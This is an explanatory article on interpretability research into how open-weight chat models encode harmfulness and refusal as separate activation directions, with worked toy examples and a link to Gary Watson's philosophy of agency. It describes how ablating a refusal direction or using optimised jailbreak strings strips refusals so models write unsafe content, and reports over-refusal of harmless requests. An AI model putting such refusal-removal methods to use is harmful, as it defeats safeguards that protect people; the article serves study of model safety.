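# Separate activation directions for harmfulness judgment and refusal in language models, and Gary Watson's distinction between valuing and desiring

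## What is an activation direction, and why compare harm judgment with refusal?

Chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, refuse some requests, usually with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have looked for the internal signals involved in refusal. Work since 2025 reports two such signals, one that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that makes the model refuse.

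On most requests the two signals agree, which makes them hard to tell apart, but sometimes they differ. A model may refuse a harmless request even though its internal state resembles the state that other harmless requests produce. This is called over-refusal, and it often happens because the request sounds dangerous, like a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A model may also answer a harmful request even though its internal state resembles the state that other harmful requests produce. This happens with some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported both kinds of case in Llama and Qwen chat models in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. These models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that define them, and so can read and alter what happens inside.

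The philosopher Gary Watson argued in *Free Agency* (1975) that what a person judges worth doing can differ from what moves that person to act. At first sight, a language model seems to show the same split when it refuses a request it represents as harmless or answers one it represents as harmful.

Whether it is one depends a good deal on what "registers" means here, and that is a technical matter.

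### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers: 18 of them in Gemma 2B, 32 in Llama 3 8B, 80 in Llama 2 70B. Each layer has two components that add something to each list. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms what has accumulated at that token. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions, where xᵢ is the list at token i:

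x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Here, "activation" means this list of numbers at one token and one layer. The running total is called the residual stream. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that the components read from and write to. Because the components work by adding to this total, an experimenter can add to it too, and the later layers will process the altered list like any other.

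After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. So whether a reply opens with "I cannot" depends on the activation at the last token of the prompt.

The prompt continues past the user's last word because software wraps the user's text in a chat template. The template puts a marker before the text to open the user's turn, then a marker after it to close that turn and usually another to open the assistant's. In Llama 3 Instruct, five template tokens follow the user's text. These tokens are the same for every request, but their activations differ because attention brings in information from everything before them.

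Zhao and colleagues read harmfulness from the activation at the last instruction token, which is the final token of the user's own words. They read refusal at the last prompt token, which is the final template token before the reply. Both tokens come at or after the end of the request, so the activation at either one can reflect the whole request. Zhao and colleagues became interested in the template because they observed that a model may stop refusing a harmful prompt when they delete the template tokens after it.

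### How models learn to refuse

A model trained only to predict text does not consistently refuse any kind of request, so developers teach it to refuse in later training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on requests paired with the replies they want, including refusals. Many then have the model write replies and train it to favour the better ones, using reinforcement learning or a related method. Arditi and colleagues class the Qwen and Yi chat models they studied as aligned by fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models as aligned by preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons between better and worse replies.

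*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally used this training to teach models a refusal boundary, where the model either complies fully or refuses outright depending on the user's intent. The paper also shows that the model's response can then depend heavily on wording. When two prompts asked for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, OpenAI's o3, which had this kind of training, answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how".

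For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe reply with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is, while a refusal that includes an explanation and a usable alternative can score well. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that also moves beyond bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in the experiments of Arditi and Zhao are older than this change, and they still mostly either refuse or comply.

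Under either target, the reward depends on what the model writes, not on how it computes the answer. The model might use a single internal variable both to judge harm and to decide whether to refuse. Or it might learn to recognize harm from its pretraining text, which contains plenty about what hurts people, and then develop a separate signal for refusal during safety training, with the harm signal triggering the refusal signal. The two designs would behave identically on ordinary requests, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal activations.

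### Directions, with a worked example

A list of two numbers marks a point on a plane, and a list of four thousand marks a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property varies, such as harmfulness, which increases one way along the line and decreases the other. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts this way. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found representations that are curved or spread over several subspaces. They also caution that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only way, or the whole way, the model represents refusal.

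Two dimensions are enough to show every operation that the experiments use. Write an activation as (a, b). Suppose that, at some chosen token and layer, the average activation over a set of harmful prompts is (4, 1) and the average over a set of harmless prompts is (1, 1). Subtracting one average from the other gives the difference in means:

(4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0)

This is the harmfulness direction of the toy model. It lies entirely along a, because b has the same average in both sets and cancels out. Its length, 3, is the distance between the two averages, and dividing by that length gives the unit direction (1, 0). Arditi and colleagues subtracted averages in the same way in real models, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They did this at every layer and every template token after the user's words, then picked the candidate direction that worked best.

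Suppose a new prompt produces the activation (3.5, 2). To find how far it lies along the direction, we project it onto the unit direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the results: 3.5 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3.5. On this scale the harmful average is 4 and the harmless average is 1, so the halfway point is 2.5 and the new prompt falls on the harmful side. A rule that labels everything above 2.5 as harmful is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations. Researchers more often use a learning algorithm to find a probe's weights and threshold from labelled examples.

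Steering means adding the direction to the activation while the model runs. Adding it once, unscaled, gives (3.5, 2) + (3, 0) = (6.5, 2), well past the harmful average. Subtracting it gives (0.5, 2), on the harmless side. Experimenters usually scale the direction to control how strongly they steer.

Ablation removes the direction. Take the projection, 3.5, multiply the unit direction by it, and subtract:

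(3.5, 2) − 3.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 2)

The value of b is unchanged. The value of a is now 0, as it would be for any other prompt, harmful or harmless. Ablation therefore makes all prompts alike in this respect. It doesn't make a harmful prompt look like a typical harmless one, which has an a value of 1 in this example.

The cosine similarity of two directions is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose the toy model also has a refusal direction, (1, 3), and that adding it makes the model refuse while removing it stops the model refusing. Its cosine with (3, 0) is 3 / (3 × √10), or about 0.32. The directions are clearly different, but they are not independent, because adding (1, 3) to push the model towards refusal also raises a by 1, a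 third of the gap between harmless and harmful. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random almost always have a cosine near 0, so a low cosine shows that two directions differ but not what either of them does.

The choice of prompts can also make harm and refusal hard to separate. Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all plainly harmless ones, so a difference in means between the two sets could reflect harm, refusal or a mixture of both. Arditi and colleagues, who wanted to control refusal, increased this overlap in their validation and test sets by dropping harmful prompts that the model leaned towards answering and harmless ones that it leaned towards refusing. Separating harm from refusal requires the kinds of prompts they dropped, so Zhao and colleagues collected four groups: harmful requests that the model refused, harmful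 ones it accepted, harmless ones it refused and harmless ones it accepted.

### Reading a signal and showing that the model uses it

If a probe sorts harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, the model's activations contain information that distinguishes them, but the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021) explains why in *Probing Classifiers*. The probe is trained separately, on the activations of a finished model, so its success doesn't show whether anything later in the model depends on that information. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) calls decodability "a property of a reader", which in this case is the probe.

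Ablation can distinguish two versions of the toy model that no probe at this layer could tell apart. In the first version, the next layer triggers a refusal whenever a is above 2.5, so the model refuses the prompt at (3.5, 2) but answers it after ablation moves the activation to (0, 2). In the second, the next layer triggers a refusal whenever b is above 1.5. The activations are the same, so the probe for harm is just as accurate, but the model refuses the prompt both before and after ablation because nothing downstream depends on a.

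This happens in real networks. In an experiment Belinkov describes, researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it was useless for the task, yet probes could still recover it. Sometimes a probe is accurate because it is a powerful classifier that has memorised its examples. A standard check is to retrain it on random labels. If it does nearly as well, its original accuracy reveals little about the model.

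A model can also use information that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, and tested whether they used an activation by patching it, which means replacing it with one from a different input. In the middle layers, patching the tokens that covered the objects changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes read the count very well from those tokens, but patching them no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many small features and removed them in groups. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

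Testing whether a model uses this information therefore requires intervening on its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the method of removing the information and checking whether behaviour changes. Steering is the complementary test, which adds the signal instead. Neither test is conclusive. Behaviour may stay the same after the removal because the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere or reaches the same result by another route. If behaviour does change, the intervention may have disturbed more than its target, since networks spread information over many units and each unit has many functions. Barez and colleagues therefore count successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism. They also warn that a direction found on one set of prompts may fail on another.

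Such a result also depends on how the experimenter measures behaviour. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a short list, such as "I apologize" or "As an AI". This method can mislead. In one of their examples, an altered model wrote that it could not help with a break-in and then outlined the steps. They therefore use a separate classifier to judge whether the reply is unsafe.

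Zhao and colleagues found that steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. An experimenter who counted only refusals might well conclude that the directions were interchangeable. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs to test another behaviour that the two should affect differently, such as the model's answer when asked whether the request could cause harm.

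## How can a single direction control refusal?

Chat models open their refusals in only a few ways. Gemma 2B usually begins with "I cannot", and the Qwen chat models begin with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Whether a model refuses therefore depends largely on how much probability it gives to a few first words, and a shift in its activations along one direction can be enough to change the outcome. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in all 13 chat models they studied. The models came from five open-weight families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

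### Choosing the direction

The candidate directions were the differences in mean activation between the 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, one for each layer and template token, or 160 in Llama 3 8B. The harmful prompts included a request for a virus that destroys data, and the harmless ones included a request for a Memorial Day speech.

To compare candidates quickly, they used the log-odds of refusal. If P is the total probability that the model gives to its usual refusal openings at the last prompt token, then

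log-odds of refusal = log(P / (1 − P))

Log-odds of 0 mean that the model is equally likely to refuse or not, and positive log-odds mean that it is more likely to refuse. Using another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts, the researchers looked for the candidate direction whose ablation gave the lowest average log-odds on the harmful prompts. Adding the direction also had to raise the average log-odds on the harmless prompts above 0, and ablating it had to leave the model's next-word probabilities on those prompts nearly unchanged. The researchers excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only stop the model from writing the word "I".

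In Llama 3 8B, the chosen direction came from layer 12, at the first template token after the user's text. Ablating it lowered the average log-odds of refusal on harmful prompts to −9.7, or odds of roughly 1 to 16,000. Adding it raised the average on harmless prompts to 7.7, or more than 2,000 to 1 in favour of refusing. Adding the chosen direction had a weaker effect in Llama 3 70B, where it raised the log-odds only to 0.13, barely better than even.

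Arditi and colleagues then tested the chosen directions on full replies. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories, including malware, fraud and physical harm. Ablating the direction at every layer and every token sharply reduced the refusals, and many replies were unsafe. For example, Llama 3 8B had declined to write an article accusing a US president of heroin addiction, but it wrote one with the direction removed. In a test on 100 harmless requests, adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse requests such as a question about the benefits of yoga.

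### What the direction might represent

The two sets of prompts differ in harm, but the procedure selects a direction for its effect on refusal, so the selected direction could represent either harm or refusal. A small example shows why the tests can't distinguish the two. Suppose an early layer computes a harm score h, a later layer turns it into a refusal score r = h − 2, and the model refuses whenever r is above 0. Harmful prompts have h = 4 and harmless prompts have h = 1.

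| Prompt | Intervention | h | r | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | none | 4 | 2 | refuses |
| Harmful | set h to 0 | 0 | −2 | answers |
| Harmful | set r to 0 | 4 | 0 | answers |
| Harmless | none | 1 | −1 | answers |
| Harmless | add 3 to h | 4 | 2 | refuses |
| Harmless | add 3 to r | 1 | 2 | refuses |

Both scores differ by 3 between the two kinds of prompt, so a difference in means could pick up either one. Both also pass the removal and addition tests. Excluding the last layers rules out directions that merely block a word, but not h. Ablating at every token makes the result even harder to interpret, because it erases the direction from both the user's words and the template, and so doesn't show where the model was using the direction.

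Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and acknowledged that it might represent harm or danger, or might have no simple interpretation. They also noted that two earlier groups had treated a model's representation of harmfulness as distinct from its representation of refusal.

A later comparison suggests that the standard direction is a mixture. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed several differences in means at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The standard direction is the mean activation on harmful prompts that the model refused minus the mean on harmless prompts that it answered. They also compared refused with answered prompts within each category. The resulting direction had a cosine with the standard one of about 0.47 for harmful prompts and only about 0.10 for harmless prompts. Both cosines should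 be high if the standard direction represented only refusal.

These numbers are less clear-cut than they look. The harmful prompts that a model answers may be milder than the ones it refuses, in which case the 0.47 partly reflects harm. The direction for refused harmless prompts was also the least stable of those compared, and its cosine with the standard direction rose to 0.39 when the standard direction was built from another dataset.

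### Many directions that work

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found refusal directions by gradient descent rather than by averaging prompts. They started with a random vector and adjusted it in small steps to reduce an error. The error was large if the model still refused harmful requests after ablation, still answered harmless requests after addition, or changed its replies to harmless requests after ablation. They applied this method to Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The resulting directions controlled refusal at least as well overall as differences in means and had fewer side effects. Ablating a refusal direction tends to lower a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, but the drop was about 40% smaller on average with the new directions.

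They then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. The regions they searched for are cones, which contain every mixture of a few basis directions b₁ to bₙ in which no weight is negative:

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0

If the basis directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane between them, and (0.6, 0.8) lies inside it. The cone excludes negative weights because they could push against refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. As the cones gained dimensions, more of the sampled directions failed, and within the Qwen family this happened faster in the smaller models.

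The directions in a cone that control refusal could still belong to a single mechanism, since they may all feed the same later step. Even directions at right angles can affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two refusal directions at right angles, the other became weaker in later layers, because the nonlinear layers in between mix the two. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the other and the model's activations unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly meet this standard and still control refusal, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together produced more harmful answers than ablating the difference-in-means direction.

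They conclude from this that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the cones. They trained every direction towards the same target replies, which they had generated by ablating or adding the difference in means, so the search may have found several directions that affect the same mechanism. They list the shared targets as a limitation. Optimisation might also produce a direction that no input affects. To check, they searched for strings of text that weaken the first independent direction when added to a harmful prompt, and the model answered 36% of the time with the strings they found. Input can therefore affect this direction, although these optimised strings are unlike ordinary requests.

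### Different reasons for refusing

These experiments concern requests that models refuse because they are harmful. Models also refuse requests that are unclear or that they cannot carry out, and Joad and colleagues asked whether those refusals use the same direction. They compared 11 categories of prompt in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Two concern a model's limits, such as requests to transcribe audio or questions that treat the model as a person. Two cover incomplete and unanswerable requests, and the last covers over-refusal.

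The directions differed a good deal. In Gemma, those for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine similarity of 0.92, but the figure for general safety and incomplete requests was only 0.13. Sampling noise can't explain the gap, because repeated estimates of the direction for a single category had average cosine similarities above 0.95.

Yet steering along these directions had much the same effect. At high strength, each of the 11 made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful test prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob that trades refusal of harmful requests against over-refusal. That may overstate how similar the directions are, since a model that refuses nearly everything will look the same whichever direction caused it. The directions for non-safety categories also took effect more gradually, and in Qwen the direction for incomplete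 requests did almost nothing.

The directions differed more under ablation. In Gemma, ablating a direction from any single category turned at most about 14% of the model's refusals into answers. Ablating a direction built from short questions drawn across the categories turned 79%, averaged over five random draws. In Llama, the best single-category direction turned about 40%, and the cross-category direction turned 66%. In Qwen, by contrast, ablating the over-refusal direction alone removed most refusals.

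The choice of prompts mattered even within one safety dataset. Two sets of 32 harmful prompts produced one direction that removed 2% of Gemma's refusals and another that removed 76%. A direction that fails is therefore weak evidence that no single direction would work. Arditi and colleagues reduced the risk of choosing an ineffective direction by measuring each candidate's effects first, and they described their result as an existence proof.

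The clearest evidence that a single direction has limited control over refusal comes from Joad and colleagues, who ablated one safety-derived direction in Gemma and tested the model on prompts it had previously refused. Refusals in the six safety and policy categories fell to 15% or less, but Gemma still refused between 34% and 45% of the incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and personal requests.

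To explain why the directions have overlapping effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For each category, they ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At layer 20 of Gemma, where the dictionary had 16,384 features, any two categories shared at least 767 of their top 1,000. The directions may be different mixtures of largely the same features, which would explain why adding enough of almost any of them produces a refusal.

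A single direction also explains over-refusal poorly. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" Ablating one general refusal direction cut the refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20% but reduced over-refusal less. The directions for over-refusal varied from task to task, and their average had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the general direction.

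### Whether a model refuses and how it words the refusal

The directions also produce different kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues asked steered models how to steal money from an old lady. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests produced a reply that began "I can't understand what you're saying", while steering along the general safety direction produced a reply that theft is illegal. When they steered Gemma along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person, every refusal they classified cited the model's own limits. In Llama and Qwen, the same direction more often led to refusals on safety grounds, so the link between direction and wording is weaker in those models.

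To separate wording from refusal, Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, started with questions that Gemma 2 9B already declines, such as "What is your exact system prompt?" (A system prompt is the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's text.) They added the difference in mean activations between harmful and ordinary prompts, then counted words and phrases associated with dangerous content. The count rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave between 1.13 and 2.16. The model still declined more than 80% of the time, but the reasons it gave changed. For example, its response to a request for its safety guidelines now mentioned information "that could be used to harm others".

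The test used only ten questions, and the list of phrases included "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects a more formulaic style of refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect was smaller, and most of the stronger settings made the output incoherent. The reverse intervention, adding the direction for system-prompt questions to harmful requests, changed the wording much less.

Even so, the standard direction seems to carry more than a command to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova added a difference-in-means vector like the one Arditi and colleagues used, and it made the model talk about harm even though the model was refusing anyway. This doesn't show that the model came to represent the question as harmful, because the vector might act directly on the choice of words.

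They also found that refusal of harmful requests and refusal of system-prompt questions can fail separately. Removing 250 features tied to harmful requests cut refusal of those requests from 100% to 55% and left refusal of system-prompt questions at 100%. Removing 250 features tied to system-prompt questions cut refusal of those questions to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful requests. However, the model gave softer deflections to many of the system-prompt questions it no longer refused, and it disclosed little more than before.

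### What "single direction" still means

A single direction may be enough to control refusal even if many others would also work. Much of the dispute comes from confusing the claim that one direction is enough with the claim that only one works. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) extracted sets of one, two, three and five directions from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B to test whether larger sets gave better control. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was nearly as good as five. Different extraction methods also gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, much as Wollschläger and colleagues had found. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of refusal removal, similarly argues that removing refusal may not require several directions even if a model represents it in several dimensions.

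The result changed when Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse everything and then asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. They could not reliably control these refusals even with five directions. Ablating the directions had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's replies incoherent. These directions are not fully comparable with the safety directions, because the researchers extracted them from the end of completed replies and the safety directions from prompts alone. But ablating the safety directions also did little to stop the instructed refusals, and that result does not depend on how they extracted the new directions.

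A single direction can control refusal, but within a narrower scope than the title of the 2024 paper suggests. In the open-weight models tested, one well-chosen direction can usually stop or start the refusals that harmful requests trigger. Other directions can do the same, and refusals with other causes often persist after the chosen direction is removed. The studies that narrowed the claim used models of 14 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unknown how far their findings hold in larger models. It also remains unclear whether such a direction represents a judgment of harm or the refusal itself, because in the toy example above, changing either the harm score or the refusal score alone was enough to start or stop a refusal.

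## What shows that harmfulness is encoded apart from refusal?

Zhao and colleagues started from the observation that chat models refused harmful requests much less often when the chat template tokens after the request were removed. In Llama 2, these tokens only mark the end of the user's turn, so deleting them removes none of the request. The researchers inferred that, at least in some cases, refusal forms while the model processes the template.

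The deletion provides only suggestive evidence. Developers train chat models on prompts that include the template, so a model might refuse less simply because a prompt without its usual ending is unfamiliar. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the template in place and compared the activations on either side of it.

### Where the mismatched requests fall

Zhao and colleagues sorted plain requests, with no jailbreak wording, into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. In two of the groups, the model behaved as its developers intended, refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. The researchers used these two groups as reference clusters, meaning sets of activations that lie near one another. The informative requests are the harmful ones that the model accepted and the harmless ones that it refused.

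For each mismatched request, the researchers measured which cluster its activation was closer to. One version of the measure subtracts one cosine similarity from another:

s = cos(activation, refused harmful cluster) − cos(activation, accepted harmless cluster)

If the two cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, then s is 0.2 and the request falls on the refused harmful side. A negative s puts it on the accepted harmless side. The mismatched groups should land in opposite places depending on what the activations mainly reflect:

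| Mismatched group | If activations reflect harm | If activations reflect behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | near refused harmful | near accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | near accepted harmless | near refused harmful |

In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models, the activations for mismatched requests (harmful ones the model accepted and harmless ones it refused) tended to group by harmfulness at the last instruction token. By the last prompt token, after only template text, they tended to group by whether the model refused.

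The clusters at the last instruction token might reflect wording rather than harm. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of how such directions develop during training, warns that a direction can separate its own test examples very well by using superficial cues in vocabulary or structure. The refused harmless requests are some evidence against this explanation. Such requests often sound dangerous, so a signal that responded only to alarming words would place them with the harmful ones, but at the last instruction token they clustered with the harmless ones. Subtler cues could still explain the clusters, for instance if the harmful and harmless requests came from collections written in different styles.

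Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the second half. The activations at the last prompt token may still reflect the model's judgment of harm, but that judgment may be wrong. If the model misjudged a harmful request as harmless, the request would fall in the harmless cluster and the model would accept it. On this account, the template tokens hold a second, less accurate estimate of harm, and there is no separate refusal signal. Both explanations predict the same clusters, so clustering cannot decide between them.

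The researchers also checked the neighbouring tokens, which in Llama 2 were all the template tokens and the three tokens before the template. They averaged s over the middle layers and looked for positions where accepted harmful requests scored high and refused harmless requests scored low. Only the last instruction token met both conditions in every model. Earlier tokens do worse, as expected, because the model reaches them before the request is complete. The template tokens' failure doesn't rule out a harm signal there. Clusters reflect whatever varies most at a given position, so a weaker harm signal could be present without determining where the requests fall.

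### What "belief" means here

Zhao and colleagues use the model's "belief" to mean which of the two clusters an activation is nearer to, and by how much. The term implies nothing more about the model's mind. They measure the harmfulness belief for a request at the last instruction token and the refusal belief at the last prompt token.

The two scores do not always match. For some requests that a model wrongly refuses, the refusal score is on the refusing side but the harmfulness score is on the harmless side. Some jailbreaks produce the opposite mismatch. Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds: strings of characters optimised to defeat refusal, persuasive rewordings, and templates that wrap around a request. Overall, the jailbreak prompts had negative refusal scores, but some still had large harmfulness scores.

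In the abstract they posted in July 2025, Zhao and colleagues wrote that certain jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal "without reversing" the harm belief. Their abstract for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, uses "without suppressing" instead. Unlike the second wording, the first allows the harm signal to shrink a good deal as long as it stays on the harmful side. The project page uses "without radically suppressing", which seems the safest reading of the results, since the harm score remained large for only some of the prompts.

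### Two directions that both cause refusal

For their interventions, Zhao and colleagues took the harmfulness direction from the last instruction token, as the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters there. They took the refusal direction from the last prompt token. They report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two directions in Llama 2, which makes them nearly perpendicular.

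That figure comes from one model. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted both directions from newer models at the same two positions, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity depended heavily on the layer, peaking around layer 12, where they describe the directions as tightly coupled, and falling in the late layers. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no similar peak in the middle layers, then rose sharply at layer 28. A single figure for the similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions therefore leaves out a lot, even for one model.

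Adding either direction made all three models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not separate the two. However, Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. This makes sense if the harmfulness direction carries some information about the content of the request, since fraud and violence are harmful in different ways but a model can decline both with the same sentence. The difference is only one of degree, because the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared also differed between categories. "The harmfulness direction" is therefore an average over several kinds of harm, and it may fit some kinds better than others.

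### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues used a reply inversion task to separate the two directions by their effects. Normally, a harmful request leads to a negative reply, such as "Sorry, I cannot", and a harmless one leads to an affirmative reply, such as "Certainly". The task swaps these replies so that recognising harm and producing a refusal lead to different words.

The researchers restate the request in the third person, for example "User wants to make a cake", and then ask: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." A direction that raises the model's estimate of harm should push the reply towards "Certainly", while one that only makes the model produce the language of refusal should push it towards "No".

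Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

| Request | Intervention | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | none | "No" |
| Make a cake | add the harmfulness direction | "Certainly" |
| Make a cake | add the refusal direction | "No" |
| Make a bomb | none | "Certainly" |
| Make a bomb | subtract the harmfulness direction | "No" |
| Make a bomb | add the refusal direction | "No" |

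Adding the harmfulness direction to an ordinary request for a cake recipe makes the model decline, while adding it to the inverted question about the cake makes the model answer "Certainly". A direction that merely favoured negative or affirmative words could not produce both results. Each reply would be right in its setting if the request were harmful. Similarly, subtracting the direction from the bomb prompt changes the reply to the one that would be right for a harmless request.

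The same change to the activations altered the model's behaviour in two different ways, which is the study's best evidence that the harmfulness direction has to do with harm.

### What the bomb reply reveals about the refusal direction

The refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues infer that adding it doesn't change the model's judgment of harm, because the model generally keeps answering "No" about harmless requests. But the model already answered "No" about the cake without the direction, so it would also keep doing so if the direction pushed it towards negative words, whatever the effect on the harm signal.

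The bomb example partly separates these possibilities. Without intervention, the model correctly answers "Certainly" when asked whether making a bomb could cause harm. Steering along the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". If the direction left the model's judgment of harm unchanged and the reply simply reported that judgment, the answer would stay "Certainly". Taken at face value, "No" means that the model now classes a bomb as harmless, which would be a strange effect for a direction that makes models refuse. More likely, as Zhao and colleagues explain in their slides, the refusal direction directly triggers words that express refusal. "No" is such a word, and the push towards it overrides whatever answer the harm signal would have produced.

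That explanation preserves the claim that the two directions differ, but it weakens the argument that the harm judgment is unchanged. If the refusal direction can force the model to answer "No" about a bomb, then we can no longer use a "No" about a cake to measure the harm judgment.

This leaves a lot open, because a simple rule with two signals reproduces both the replies in the table and the steering results. Let h be the harm signal and r the push towards refusal words. Suppose the model refuses an ordinary request when h + r is above 0, and answers the inverted question with "No" when r − h is above 0. Suppose also that h is −2 for the cake and 2 for the bomb, that r starts at 0, and that each intervention changes its own signal by 4. With the refusal direction added, the cake scores 4 − (−2) = 6 on the inverted question and the bomb scores 4 − 2 = 2, so both get "No". In the steering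 results, adding 4 to either h or r raises the cake's h + r from −2 to 2, so the model refuses.

Suppose the refusal direction also raises h by 1, making every request look somewhat more harmful. The cake then scores 4 − (−1) = 5 and the bomb scores 4 − 3 = 1, so both replies are still "No". The test can't distinguish a refusal direction that leaves the harm signal alone from one that shifts it moderately, because the push towards "No" hides the shift. The test does show that the refusal direction doesn't raise the harm signal enough to outweigh its own push towards negative words. The harmfulness direction, by contrast, moves the reply away from "No".

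According to the paper's abstract, steering along the refusal direction "tends to" elicit refusals without reversing the judgment of harm, which is a more cautious claim than the inference from the cake. A direct check would add the refusal direction early in the prompt and then measure the harm signal, instead of asking the model a question whose answer the direction can distort.

### When the model can answer freely

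Limiting the reply to two words adds to the difficulty, because the model has no way to decline. Zhao and colleagues summarised the paper in a forum post, where a reader asked whether the task's graph, labelled "refusal rate", really showed how often the model answered "No". They confirmed that it did. The reader objected that answering a question with "No" is not refusing to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name "refusal direction" is mainly functional, and that the direction may work at a shallower level than a true refusal, by eliciting refusal words whose meaning depends on the context. They also wondered whether models represent the idea of declining at all, or whether refusal for a model is just producing those words.

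The same reader asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No". The researchers expected mixed responses but gave no figures. They thought the steered model might ignore the question about harm and decline to answer, or might sometimes still say something like "No". An outright refusal would be easier to interpret than a "No", because nobody would mistake it for a judgment that the bomb is safe.

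Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, ran a version of this test on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. After a harmful request, they added that someone wonders whether it could cause harm, and asked the model to help classify it, without dictating the words of the answer. Steering away from compliance made the model refuse the task ("I cannot assist"), while steering towards lower perceived harm made it give the wrong answer ("it is safe"). The average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1, similar to the figure for Llama 2.

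This evidence is helpful but has a weakness. Yong and Bach obtained their harm direction by using system prompts to make a model label requests as safe or unsafe, then averaging activations over the replies. A direction built from replies that call things safe might simply make the model write that something is safe. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their direction from the user's words, before the model had written anything. Yong and Bach also describe the pattern of outputs in a short appendix but give no rates.

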